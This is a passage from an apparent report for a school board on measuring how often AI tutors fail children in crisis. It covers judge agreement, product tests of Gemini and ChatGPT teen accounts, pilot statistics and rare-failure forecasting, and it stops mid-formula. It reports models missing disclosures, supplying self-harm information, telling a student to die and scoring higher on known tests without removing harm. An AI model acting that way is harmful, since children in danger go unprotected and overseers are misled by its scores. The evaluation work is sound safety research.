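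The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

Two people checked 200 replies for Park and colleagues, and the judge's kappa was 0.83 with one and 0.82 with the other. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The sample contained equal numbers of replies at each of the four levels, so chance agreement would be about 25%. A kappa of 0.82 then means that the judge and the person chose the same level for about 86% of replies.

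A vendor that reports only percentage agreement may be hiding a useless judge. If 2% of replies are failures, a judge that passes every reply will agree with a careful expert 98% of the time, but its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, will be zero.

Judge errors matter most when failures are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 replies are dangerous. A strict judge catches 18 of them but also flags 5% of the 980 acceptable replies, which adds 49 false alarms. The measured failure rate is then 6.7%, more than three times the true rate of 2%. If a lenient judge caught only 10 of the 20 and raised no false alarms, the measured rate would be 1%. To correct for both kinds of error, people should reread every reply the judge flagged and a random sample of those it passed.

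KIDBench shows that the choice of judge can affect scores. Arif and colleagues tried seven models as judges on the same 100 replies and chose the strictest. The other six gave average scores between 0.08 and 0.47 points higher. Nobody compared the chosen judge's scores directly with experts' scores, so KIDBench is better for comparing models than for deciding whether one is safe enough.

### Testing the product that pupils will use

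A vendor may quote a good score for the language model inside its tutor, but that score covers only part of the product. KORA notes that its model test leaves out filters, age handling, parental controls and ways of alerting a person. These can make the tutor safer than its model or add faults. The choice of model still matters, since median scores in KORA's tests ranged from 75% for Anthropic's models to 13% for Mistral's.

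*MinorBench* (Khoo, Chua and Shong, 2025) drew on pupils' use of a real chatbot at a middle school and found that six models' safety with children varied substantially with their standing instructions. Park and colleagues tested both instructions and filters on a sample of their scenarios. Telling the models that they were teaching assistants reduced failures from 41.8% to 37.9%. A filter that used a detailed list of educational risks reduced them to 11.7%, but 28% of adaptive conversations still failed. Ordinary filters may do worse. *Child Safety in Generative AI* (Kong, 2026) used prompts based on expert guidelines and real incidents, and found that Llama Guard, a widely used family of filters, struggled to recognise unsafe requests related to education.

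KORA later tested finished products through the interface children use. KORA's *We Evaluated the AI Apps Kids Use Most* covers 11 apps and 1,144 conversations, 47% of which failed. Apps built for school did better than companions and general assistants. Eight of the 11 apps had no real way for a child to report abuse to an authority that could act. Testing the model alone could not have revealed this. The scores for individual risks are rough because KORA ran only four conversations per risk on each app. An app that mishandled a risk half the time would still have a 1 in 16 chance of passing all four.

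The district's testers should use a pupil account on a school laptop, with the school's settings and filters. They should also check whether each alert reaches the person meant to receive it. The board would learn more about the alert system from a test disclosure at nine on a Friday evening than from another hundred prompts during office hours.

### Gemini K–12

Common Sense Media's *Gemini K–12* (9 January 2026) assesses the version of Gemini that schools provide through Google's education accounts and rates it high risk.

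The testers tried 13 mental health topics. Gemini recognised some clear signs of crisis in short conversations but could miss psychosis and mania unless the tester described the symptoms plainly. When it did express concern about a tester's delusions, it dropped the subject as soon as the tester insisted that nothing was wrong. In another conversation it responded properly to a statement about self-harm, which a test of single messages would have recorded as a success, but in the next exchange it gave information that could have helped a child self-harm.

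Some protections worked. Gemini refused romantic and sexual roleplay, made clear that it was a computer, and ended conversations it classed as unsafe. But it handled explicit sexual questions inconsistently. It also gave every pupil marked "under 18" the same answers, from kindergarten to the last year of high school, at an average reading level suited to a 16-year-old.

The settings gave schools little control. Administrators could read stored transcripts, but they had almost no way to get alerts and could not switch off conversations about mental health. Pupils could easily leave Guided Learning, the mode used in the Sierra Leone trial. A district hoping for the gains seen there would need a teacher in the room to keep pupils in that mode.

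Common Sense Media's assessment mostly reports examples and patterns, with few failure rates. It is therefore a good source of situations to test, but the board can't use it to estimate how often Gemini fails, particularly since Google has had nearly a year to change the model.

### ChatGPT for Teens

The Youth AI Safety Institute's assessment *ChatGPT for Teens* (October 2026) does give rates. The Institute, part of Common Sense Media, tested teenagers' accounts from 13 July to 17 August, then repeated the tests from 25 August to 28 September, after OpenAI had launched its teen mode. The testers rated the product an unacceptable risk for under-18s.

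Three psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of the 390 mental health prompts called for a crisis resource, meaning a hotline, a specific kind of professional or a general medical service. The table shows how ChatGPT answered those 201 prompts on accounts registered to 13-year-olds.

| Share of replies that | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Gave any crisis resource | 77% | 74% |
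| Named a hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the teenager to a specific professional | 68% | 58% |
| Encouraged the teenager to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The share of missed referrals was more than one in four after the launch and almost as high before it. The difference of three percentage points is about six replies, which could easily be chance. The fall in hotline referrals is harder to attribute to chance, especially for depression, where the share dropped from 63% to 3%. For suicide and self-harm, 88% of replies gave some resource in both rounds, below the Institute's pass mark of 95%.

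Whether these replies count as failures depends partly on the definition. Of the 201 replies after the launch, about 52 gave no crisis resource, but only about 12 failed to mention a trusted adult, so at least 40 or so of the 52 must have encouraged the teenager to tell someone. That may be nearly as useful as a hotline number in a school with a good counsellor, but it is much less useful to a teenager who has no adult to trust.

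The clinicians judged much of the advice sound, and ChatGPT refused every direct request for romantic or sexual roleplay. Its main weakness was missing disclosures. Before the launch, nearly every reply to the 201 prompts contained a question, usually a safety check such as whether the teenager felt faint, but afterwards only 13% did. Yet ChatGPT gave crisis resources in reply to 27 of 30 prompts about attention problems that didn't need them. A tutor that referred everybody would score well on a test made up entirely of crises, so a vendor should include harmless prompts and report the false alarms.

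The alerts to parents did worse. Testers played four invented teenagers in crisis, for between five minutes and an hour, on the new accounts that produced no alerts. They also sent nearly 800 prompts that warranted a crisis resource from two accounts they had used for weeks, and received four alerts. The two alerts before the launch arrived three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure, and the two after the launch arrived within an hour.

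OpenAI replied that the accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can work, and it updated its help page to say so. The Institute checked its records, found that some of the new accounts had been linked for longer, and stood by its conclusion. OpenAI's explanation can't account for those accounts, but the Institute doesn't say how many there were. The Institute's own theory, that alerts depend on a history of sensitive conversations, is based on only four alerts. Under either explanation, alerts would not protect a teenager on the first evening.

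The Institute receives industry funding but says it has sole control over its findings, though it let OpenAI check a draft for factual errors. The unfavourable rating does not suggest bias towards OpenAI, but OpenAI's competitors may be among the funders. A bigger weakness for the board is that the Institute did not calculate how often its testers agreed when they scored replies.

### What a failure share measures

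The Institute's figures estimate how often ChatGPT fails on 201 chosen prompts, so they do not mean that it fails a quarter of the teenagers who use it. To forecast failures among its own pupils, the district would also need to know how many of their conversations are risky.

Even the conditional rate depends on the mix of prompts. Suppose a tutor misses 5% of plain statements of danger and 40% of veiled hints. A test with equal numbers of each would report a failure rate of 22.5%. If nine in ten of the district's pupils in danger only hint at it, the true rate is 36.5%. Park and colleagues found that the type of risk explained far more of the variation in failures than anything else they examined, while the school subject explained almost none. The board should ask for results by type of danger, because a vendor can improve an overall score by adding easy prompts.

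A model update can also change the results. The Institute warns that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the teen mode might not have caused the differences. Running the same prompts on an adult account in both rounds would have helped, because a similar change there would have suggested that the model was the cause. A vendor can test this more easily by keeping the model fixed and switching its own instructions and filters on and off.

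Newer models aren't always safer. In KORA's tests, GPT-5.2 scored nearly 40 points higher than OpenAI's older GPT-4o, but the later GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 scored lower than GPT-5.2. The district's contract should require the vendor to name the model version behind every test result and to repeat the tests before changing the version pupils use. The district should also keep some prompts secret from the vendor because, as the Institute points out, a company can raise its score on a known test without removing the harm.

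## Running a pilot and reading its results

Tests with simulated pupils show how a tutor handles a disclosure, but not how often real pupils make one or how they word it. To find out, the district can run a pilot, in which a few schools use the tutor for a term or two while staff count what goes wrong. They will probably count no catastrophic failures, and the board will then have to decide how strong that is as evidence that the tutor is safe.

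### The rule of three

Suppose a tutor fails in a share p of conversations, and each conversation is independent of the others. The chance that one conversation goes well is 1 − p, so the chance that n conversations all go well is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Taking natural logarithms of the first equation gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, and ln 0.05 is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

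p ≈ 3/n.

This is the *rule of three*. For 30 conversations the exact formula gives 9.5% and the rule gives 10%, and the two get closer as the number of conversations grows. Medicine has the same problem with new treatments. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) recommends the rule to surgeons and credits it to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley, "If nothing goes wrong is everything alright?" A surgeon who has done 30 operations without a death can rule out only a death rate above about one in ten.

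The table shows how many failure-free conversations a pilot needs to rule out a given failure rate. The last column assumes 1,000 pilot pupils who each have one conversation per school day.

| Failure rate to rule out | Conversations needed | Time for 1,000 pupils |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 3 school days |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 1.5 school years |
| 1 in a million | 2,995,731 | 15 school years |

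All 50,000 of the district's pupils could reach 3 million conversations in about 60 school days, but giving the tutor to every pupil would amount to launching it. A pilot of realistic size can rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, and perhaps 1 in 50,000, but not a rate anywhere near 1 in a million.

The board could reasonably want more than 95% confidence when a failure might kill a child. The exact formula works at any confidence level, according to *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*. For 99%, 0.01 replaces 0.05 and the rule becomes 4.6/n, so the pilot must be about 50% larger.

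A single failure raises the 95% bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n. Even a tutor that fails only once in a million conversations, on average, has about a one-in-four chance of failing at least once in 300,000. If the board's target were 1 failure in 100,000 conversations and it required a pilot of that size to have no failures, it would reject about a quarter of the tutors that were ten times safer than the target.

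The upper bound is also a poor estimate of the true rate, which may be far lower. Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that people who use the bound to be cautious may run into problems when they put it into later calculations.

### What Rori's record rules out

Rori, the WhatsApp maths tutor, ran on an old model, but its record is still a useful example because Levonian and Henkel published nearly all the counts needed to apply the rule. Between 13 February and 1 May 2024, 8,168 pupils had 8,755 conversations with Rori. Pupils sent 54,384 of the 126,278 messages, and Rori sent the other 71,894. The researchers found no objectionable messages from Rori.

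| Unit | Number with no failure found | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Tutor message | 71,894 | 1 in 24,000 |
| Conversation | 8,755 | 1 in 2,900 |
| Pupil | 8,168 | 1 in 2,700 |

A vendor would quote the first row, but all three rows describe the same evidence. Rori sent about eight messages per conversation, so one failure per 24,000 messages is roughly one per 2,900 conversations. At that rate, the example district's 10 million conversations a year would include about 3,400 failures. Nobody has reason to think Rori failed that often, but the pilot was too small to rule it out.

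The rule also assumes that somebody would have noticed a failure. When a study reports zero events, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to reviewing medical evidence, recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, how many patients they followed, and for how long.

Rori's moderation model scored every message, and the highest score for any tutor message was 0.044 out of 1. But people read only some of the conversations, and their dashboards directed them to the most recent and the riskiest. In an earlier classroom test with 109 pupils, the researchers read a random sample of 100 of the 252 conversations and found no harmful pupil message that the filter had missed. By the rule of three, such misses could still occur in up to about 3 in 100 conversations.

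A gentle reply that agrees with a child who feels hopeless might score close to zero, in which case probably nobody would have opened the conversation. If the checks catch only half of objectionable messages, every bound in the table doubles, and the one for conversations rises to about 1 in 1,500.

The zero also depends on a definition, which excludes the three conversations in which Rori failed to correct a pupil. Of the 67 conversations that called for a correction, the filter let 40 through, so three failures amount to a rate of 7.5% among those 40. With so few cases, the exact 95% interval runs from 1.6% to 20.4% (about 1 in 60 to 1 in 5). This interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, whereas the rule of three puts the whole 5% at the upper end.

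### Messages, conversations and children

The derivation treated conversations as independent, but messages from the same child are not. Each reply depends on the ones before it, and a child who is miserable on Monday may well come back miserable on Tuesday. Two hundred good conversations with one contented pupil are therefore weaker evidence than one good conversation with each of two hundred pupils.

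Statisticians allow for this by shrinking the sample:

effective sample = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r),

where m is the number of conversations per child, and r measures how alike one child's conversations are, from 0 (no more alike than those of different children) to 1 (identical). Take a pilot with 1,000 pupils and 200 conversations each, or 200,000 in all, with no failures. If r is 0, the upper bound is about 1 in 67,000 conversations. If r is 0.1, the effective sample falls to about 9,600, and the bound is 1 in 3,200. If r is 1, the pilot has in effect observed 1,000 children once each, and the bound is 1 in 333.

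This formula is only a rough guide when the pilot finds no failures, and nobody has measured r for catastrophic failures. But r is unlikely to be close to 0, because the risk falls mostly on a few children in trouble. The board should ask for bounds per pupil and per conversation, and be suspicious of a vendor that gives only a bound per message.

For Rori, the choice between pupils and conversations hardly matters, since nearly every pupil had just one conversation. This also meant that failures that build up over weeks could not appear. The conversation was part of the introduction to the tutor, and only 39% of pupils finished it.

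Even the number of conversations depends on how researchers divide the chat logs. In the Sierra Leone trial, some pupils continued an old chat over several days, so Google and Fab AI counted a new conversation after any 20-minute gap between messages. A shorter cutoff would have produced more conversations from the same messages, and so an apparently tighter bound. The researchers also couldn't link transcripts to individual pupils, because different pairs used the same tablet in different lessons, so the trial can't provide a reliable bound per child.

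For some failures, the natural unit to count is the school. If the safeguarding lead's address is wrong, no alert from that school will reach them, however many pupils it has. If a district sends a test alert from each of five pilot schools and all five arrive, it has five observations, and the exact formula gives an upper bound of 45% on the share of schools where alerts fail. Testing the alerts in every school would be better and would take very little effort.

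### When no child in crisis turns up

The most serious weakness in Rori's record is that, as far as anyone knows, no child told it about suicidal thoughts or abuse. The only high-risk flag was a false alarm.

For the conditional failure rate, n is the number of risky conversations, and Rori had no known ones. Under the exact formula, a handful of such conversations can establish little about this rate, even if the tutor handles all of them well.

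| Risky conversations, all handled well | Upper bound on the conditional failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Rori's pilot provides no evidence against the possibility that it would fail every child in crisis, though that is a pessimistic reading because its designers had written a sensible response to high-risk messages. If one conversation in 100,000 is risky, a pilot needs almost 6 million conversations to include 59 risky ones.

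A child may also have disclosed something that the filter missed. Only 75 of the 8,755 conversations contained a flagged message or one that scored at least 0.1. A disclosure in any of the other 8,680 would have had to be vague, misspelt or in words that the moderation model didn't recognise, but many children might disclose something that way.

A district's pilot can therefore give decent evidence that a tutor doesn't abuse or proposition ordinary pupils asking about schoolwork such as fractions. It will give much weaker evidence about whether the tutor misses pupils' disclosures, so the board will have to rely on simulated pupils and indirect methods of estimating rare failures for that.

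### The Eedi trial

A small British trial also found nothing harmful. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google and the maths platform Eedi, describes the seven-week trial, which involved 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five UK secondary schools. After a wrong answer, 91 of the pupils received a pre-written hint and the other 74 chatted with a tutor. Each chat was randomly assigned to a human tutor working alone or to LearnLM, a version of Gemini that Google had trained for teaching. A human tutor read every message LearnLM drafted and could approve, edit or replace it before the pupil saw it.

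LearnLM drafted 3,617 messages. The tutors approved 74% unchanged and edited the other 926, often only to delete an emoji. The most common reason for an edit, in 44% of cases, was pace. LearnLM kept asking questions when pupils had found the answer and wanted to leave. After the trial, the tutors reviewed the edited drafts and found no harmful content and five errors, including a message about triangles that switched into Chinese.

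The upper bound on the rate of harmful messages depends heavily on the unit. Finding none in 3,617 drafts gives a bound of about 1 in 1,200 per draft. The researchers analysed 467 sessions with LearnLM, which gives about 1 in 160 per session. At most 74 pupils used it, which gives about 1 in 25 per pupil. All three bounds are valid only if the tutors would have edited any harmful draft, because the later review didn't cover the drafts they had approved.

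When pupils retried a question they had missed, 93% got it right after a session with LearnLM, compared with 91% after a human tutor and 65% after a hint. On the first question of the next topic, 66% succeeded after LearnLM, 61% after a human tutor and 56% after a hint. LearnLM's lead of 5.5 percentage points over human tutors on that question could be due to chance, because the 95% interval runs from −1.4 to 12.4.

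Because human tutors supervised LearnLM, these results are hard to apply to an AI tutor that works alone. Whenever a human tutor rewrote a draft, the pupil answered the tutor's words, and LearnLM wrote its next draft from the corrected conversation. The tutors made roughly two edits per session, so many of these conversations don't show what LearnLM would have done by itself. Software whose errors get a little worse with each reply could look safe if a tutor kept correcting it.

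The pupils' situation was also unusual. LearnLM's standing instructions were to use a human name and not reveal that it was a bot. Pupils knew from the consent form that tutors might use AI, but their screens looked the same in both kinds of session. A pupil who thinks a teacher is reading may confide more than usual, or much less. Most chats also began after a wrong answer in a weekly maths lesson, when a child isn't most likely to mention trouble at home. And because the reviewers were looking for harmful or false content, they might have approved a draft that politely redirected a worried pupil to the maths.

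The trial is better evidence for supervised AI tutoring, but a district with 10 million conversations a year probably couldn't afford the human tutors to supervise them.

Eedi has since run a larger trial. According to Eedi's *Launched*, it involved 1,525 pupils in ten schools, and a person again checked every AI message. The trial's public registration, Eedi Labs' *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (2026), lists maths scores and other measures of learning as outcomes, but no measure of safety. The board will therefore learn little from the trial about an unsupervised tutor.

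### Counts from larger deployments

Bigger deployments could give much tighter bounds if their operators published the number of both failures and conversations. The largest public count is *2.25 Million Student AI Conversations in 138 Days* (2026) from Securly, a company that sells monitoring software to schools. It covers 193,603 American pupils using AI on school devices up to 17 April 2026. Securly's software flagged 47,429 of their prompts for signs of self-harm, violence or bullying.

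| Chatbot | Conversations | Flagged prompts | Flags per 1,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 838,344 | 35,934 | 43 |
| Gemini | 872,054 | 10,227 | 12 |
| Securly's own school chatbot | 436,975 | 848 | 2 |
| Others, including Copilot and MagicSchool | 105,103 | 420 | 4 |

Securly reports that about 2% of prompts showed such signs, but it appears to have divided the number of flagged prompts by the number of conversations. The flags also come only from districts that use its separate alert product, while the conversations come from all 1,454 districts. The last column of the table has the same flaw. An earlier edition, *1.2 Million Student AI Conversations in 80 Days* (2026), gives 24,174 flags and almost the same ratio, so the mismatch probably isn't a slip in one edition. The real share of conversations with a flag could be well above or well below 2%.

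ChatGPT still drew about twenty times as many flags per conversation as Securly's own chatbot, a gap large enough to be interesting. Pupils may use a general chatbot to talk about their troubles and the school's chatbot for homework, but the districts that use each product may also differ, and Securly has a commercial interest in the comparison. If the pattern is real, a pilot of a school tutor will contain few risky conversations, which is good for the pupils but makes the conditional failure rate even harder to measure.

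Securly counted what pupils typed but did not report how well the chatbots replied, so its figures give no failure rate for any of the chatbots. They are only a clue to the share of conversations that are risky, because many flags may be false alarms or playground insults.

The Sierra Leone trial produced 7,421 conversations and 113,344 messages. Google and Fab AI used an AI model to sort them by topic, by what the pupil wanted and by the kind of reply Gemini gave, but had no category for harmful replies or disclosures. If someone had checked every conversation and found no failure, the upper bound on the failure rate would have been about 1 in 2,500 conversations. About 2,900 of the messages (2.6%) came from conversations that had strayed from maths. A disclosure would most likely be among those, and one person could read them in a few days.

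Google also switched from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.0 Pro during that trial, on 18 November 2025. The newer model handled only about 1,950 of the conversations, so if it had no failures, the upper bound on its failure rate would have been about 1 in 650. Pooling the two models' conversations would have made the newer model look nearly four times as well tested as it was.

Khanmigo has run at a far larger scale. Khan Academy's *Learning in the Open* reports over 108 million interactions since 2023 and an average of 269,000 per weekday. Its help page, *What happens if my child or student's Khanmigo conversation gets flagged?*, explains that moderation software checks text and images and notifies the adult linked to the child's account. Neither the volume nor the procedure gives a failure rate. The board should ask Khan Academy how many conversations the software has flagged, how many of those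 involved a child in danger, and whether an "interaction" is one message or a whole conversation.

Two Australian states also run their own chatbots. iTnews' *NSW Education AI tool set to launch for students from October* reports that New South Wales was opening NSWEduChat to public school pupils from Year 5, usually aged 10 or 11, on 14 October 2025. NSW Department of Education's *Student use of NSWEduChat* describes the student version as "rigorously tested in 50 trial schools", which is not enough information to calculate a bound. The department's privacy notice for parents says the content filter may pass concerns about self-harm to the school. South Australia's EdChat alerts moderators to such messages, according to ABC News, and had a trial with 10,000 students. If staff had checked every student's conversations and found no failures, the bound would be about 1 in 3,300 students. Both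 states presumably have records of their alerts, and a district considering a similar tool has good reason to ask for the totals.

### What a pilot should record

The board should write down the question before the pilot starts. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) has a useful template, which specifies the users and systems, the conversations at issue, the failure and the period. The district might ask, "Each term, in how many of the conversations where a pupil mentions suicide, self-harm or abuse does the tutor encourage the harm or fail to alert an adult?"

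The paper also shows how hard it is to answer such questions reliably without direct records. Its estimates of American cases for 2025, based on databases of reported incidents, were a total of four harms from one database and between 10,014 and 110,025 from another.

| What to record | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Pupils offered the tutor, pupils who used it, conversations and messages, with a fixed rule for where a conversation ends | Upper bounds in every unit |
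| A code for each pupil and school, with the names kept separately | Allowance for clustering |
| The model version, instructions and filter settings on each date | Separate results for each version |
| Every flag, whether the danger was real, and when an adult read the alert | Rates of false alarms and late responses |
| Every risky conversation and the tutor's replies | The conditional failure rate |
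| Which conversations people read, and how they chose them | A judgement of how much a zero is worth |

The risky conversations that the filter misses will be the hardest to record. Reading a random sample can still leave many undetected. If staff read 300 of 200,000 unflagged conversations and find no risky ones, up to 2,000 of them (1%) could still be risky.

Schools often learn from a parent, a friend or a counsellor that a pupil is in danger. When that pupil is in the pilot, the safeguarding lead could check whether the pupil had told the tutor first, and what the tutor did. Even two or three such cases would teach the school more about how the tutor handles danger than thousands of conversations about fractions. Parents should know about these checks before they agree to the pilot.

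Staff should also record any help that the schools will lose after the pilot. For example, if a project manager reads every alert within ten minutes during the pilot, the district will still need to test how quickly whoever takes over the inbox responds.

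## Estimating failures at full scale

A pilot in a few schools will probably include too few children in danger to show how often the tutor fails them. The board can still estimate what would happen across all 50,000 pupils by multiplying five quantities:

expected injuries per year = pupils × share of pupils who have a risky conversation in a given week × weeks of use × conditional failure rate × chance that a failure leads to injury.

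Without the last quantity, the product is the expected number of failures.

| Quantity | Value in the example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils | 50,000 | The district's records |
| Share with a risky conversation each week | 0.15%, or 0.015% for a maths tutor | A figure for ChatGPT users of all ages, and rough counts of flagged prompts in schools |
| Weeks of use | 36 | The school calendar |
| Conditional failure rate | 5% | Tests with written prompts and simulated pupils |
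| Chance that a failure leads to injury | Unknown | Almost none |

This calculation leaves out cases where a tutor produces something dangerous in an ordinary lesson, as Gemini did when it told a graduate student to die. A pilot can put an upper bound on how often these failures happen, and the board should add them to the estimate separately.

### How many pupils have risky conversations

The best published figure comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimates that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week, or 1 in 670, have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. About 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The two groups overlap, so adding the percentages would count some people twice.

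Events this rare are hard to count. OpenAI compares the task to screening for a rare disease, where even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose only 0.05% of users show signs of suicidal intent, and the detection software catches 90% of them but also flags 0.1% of everyone else. It would then report about 0.145%, nearly three times the true share. OpenAI's post doesn't give the software's error rates, so readers can't correct its estimate for them.

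The figure could also be too low for the board's purposes. It leaves out children who only hint at suicide and those who disclose abuse or an eating disorder. OpenAI has acknowledged that ChatGPT sometimes fails to block content it should, usually because the filter underestimates its severity. Software that counts risky conversations could make the same mistake.

OpenAI published its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT in October 2026. According to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), a Reuters story, teenagers average less than 15 minutes a day on it, and fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours at a stretch. The story gives no figure for how often they write about suicide or abuse. Figures based on teen accounts would also miss teenagers who registered as adults. When the Youth AI Safety Institute tested adult-registered accounts over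 many days, none switched to the teen version, even after testers wrote that they were 13.

Surveys of pupils provide a rough check. In a 2023 survey by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, about 20% of American high-school students said they had seriously considered suicide in the past year, and about 9% said they had attempted it. If 15,000 of the district's pupils are in high school, about 3,000 would seriously consider suicide in a year. A weekly share of 0.15% would mean slightly less than one risky week a year for each of those 3,000. That is believable for a general chatbot that teenagers confide in, and may be too low.

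Far fewer of them would confide in a maths tutor. Securly's software flagged about twenty times as many prompts per conversation on ChatGPT as on the company's own school chatbot. Despite several flaws, this comparison makes it reasonable to try a share ten times lower for a maths tutor.

### Working through the example

At 0.15%, 75 of the 50,000 pupils would have a risky conversation in any one week. Over a school year, that gives

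50,000 × 0.0015 × 36 = 2,700

risky pupil-weeks, or weeks in which a particular pupil has at least one risky conversation. If the tutor fails in 5% of them, the district should expect 135 failures a year. With a maths tutor whose risky conversations are ten times rarer, it should expect 270 risky pupil-weeks and 13 or 14 failures.

The 5% is only a plausible guess. OpenAI reported that its newest models responded reliably more than 95% of the time in long, difficult conversations. In another test, GPT-5 gave the desired response in 91% of more than 1,000 hard conversations about self-harm and suicide. OpenAI chose these conversations because they were likely to cause failures, and it warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. It also estimates that undesired responses in real conversations on these subjects fell by 65%, but without the starting rate we can't calculate the current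 one. The later teen version did much worse in the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests, missing about a quarter of the referrals the testers thought necessary.

Failure rates are hard to estimate partly because experts disagree about what counts as a failure. When clinicians rated ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI, they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. A failure rate of 5% could easily become 10% with a different panel, so the board would do better to look at a range.

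| Expected failures a year | 1% conditional failure rate | 5% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chatbot (0.15% a week) | 27 | 135 | 675 |
| Maths tutor (0.015% a week) | 2.7 | 13.5 | 67.5 |

These numbers assume that every pupil uses the tutor every week, because OpenAI's 0.15% is a share of weekly active users. If only half the pupils use the tutor in a typical week, every number in the table halves.

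The conditional failure rate must also be measured per week, to match the count of risky weeks. A child in crisis might send ten messages in a week. If each reply has an independent 5% chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure that week is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. The general chatbot would then fail in about 1,080 pupil-weeks instead of 135.

### Forecasting from the worst prompts

A tutor may respond well to nearly everything a child writes and still fail badly on a few unusual messages, which a small test could easily miss. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) describes a way to estimate how dangerous the worst prompts will be in a set far larger than any that has been tested. Most of the researchers worked at Anthropic.

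They start by estimating a failure probability, p, for each test prompt. They can do this by sending the prompt many times and counting the dangerous replies, or by reading off the probability that the model itself assigns to a particular dangerous answer. They then convert each p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p).

A higher score means a more dangerous prompt. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century, predicts that the highest scores will usually follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the one called Gumbel, in which the highest scores fall close to a straight line:

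ln(share of prompts that score above ψ) = aψ + b,

where a is negative. They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. In a deployment with n prompts, the worst one should score near the level that only one prompt in n exceeds. Setting the share to 1/n gives

ψ(n) = −(ln n + b) ÷ a,

and p = exp(−exp(−ψ)) turns the score back into a probability.

Suppose a vendor tests a tutor on 1,000 messages in which a child discloses danger. The tutor fails more often than once in 10,000 tries on only one message in 100, and it fails once in 1,000 tries on the worst message. Written as powers of ten, those probabilities have exponents of −4 and −3, so a tenfold increase in the number of messages shrinks the exponent by a quarter. The method extends that pattern to −2.25 for 10,000 messages and about −1.69 for 100,000.

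| Messages | Failure probability of the worst one |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 180 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 in 49 |

A tester who tried each of the 1,000 messages once would probably have seen no failure at all. With the failure probabilities p₁ to pₙ of all n messages, some measured and the rest forecast, the vendor can also calculate the chance of at least one failure:

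1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

Jones and colleagues found that this chance could be high even when no single prompt failed often, because many small risks add up.

To check the method, the researchers generated 100,000 prompts seeking dangerous information about each of 19 chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 of these prompts to forecast results for sets of 10,000 to 90,000, then compared the forecasts with the actual results. The forecast for the worst prompt was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones, was off by a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the danger 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method. Underestimates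 matter most because they would lead a board to approve a tutor it should have refused.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed dangerous sentence or keyword. This takes little computation but ignores other ways of giving the same bad answer. In a smaller test with actual replies, the researchers drew at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 prompts, or at least a million in total. The forecasts were much better, off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, but a vendor would have to pay for the replies and for a judge to read them. Even 100 replies per prompt will usually miss a failure that happens once in 10,000 replies.

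A large vendor has more use for this method than a single district does. The example district would have at most 2,700 risky pupil-weeks a year, not much more than the 1,000 messages in a test. A vendor serving a hundred such districts would have up to 270,000, or 270 times the size of the test. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts at scales up to about a thousand times the test size, so this is within the range they studied.

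The method assumes that the test prompts come from the same population as the messages in real use. This held automatically in the researchers' experiments, because an AI system wrote all the prompts for both the test and the simulated deployment. It won't hold for a vendor whose staff write tidy, well-spelt disclosures for the test. Jones and colleagues suggest building test sets from earlier usage or a small trial, which for a tutor would mean the district's pilot. But the pilot may contain only a handful of disclosures, and the method needs at least ten high scores to fit its line.

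### Sampling from an unsafe copy

Another way to measure a rare failure is to make it more common, then correct the estimate for that change. Statisticians have long used this method, called importance sampling. Wu and Hilton (2024), of the non-profit Alignment Research Center, tried it on very small models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They estimated how often random strings of text would make a model choose a particular next word, when the true probability was between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They found the true values by running each model on about 4.3 billion strings, but limited their estimation methods to about 65,000 runs.

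Wu and Hilton's importance sampling steered the inputs towards strings that were more likely to produce the word. It beat an alternative that extrapolated from the model's internal scores, and both beat ordinary random sampling. But the test involved a single word after a random string, which is very different from a reply to an unhappy child.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, apply importance sampling to whole replies. They keep the prompt fixed and draw replies from a deliberately unsafe copy of the model. To make the copy, they compare the model's internal activity on safe and unsafe examples, then add the difference to that activity as the model writes. They also blend the copy with the original model, or use the copy only for the opening words, so that the original could still have given the resulting replies.

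They then weight each reply by how much less likely the original model was to write it:

estimated failure probability = (1/k) × sum of [h × P(reply from original) ÷ P(reply from unsafe copy)],

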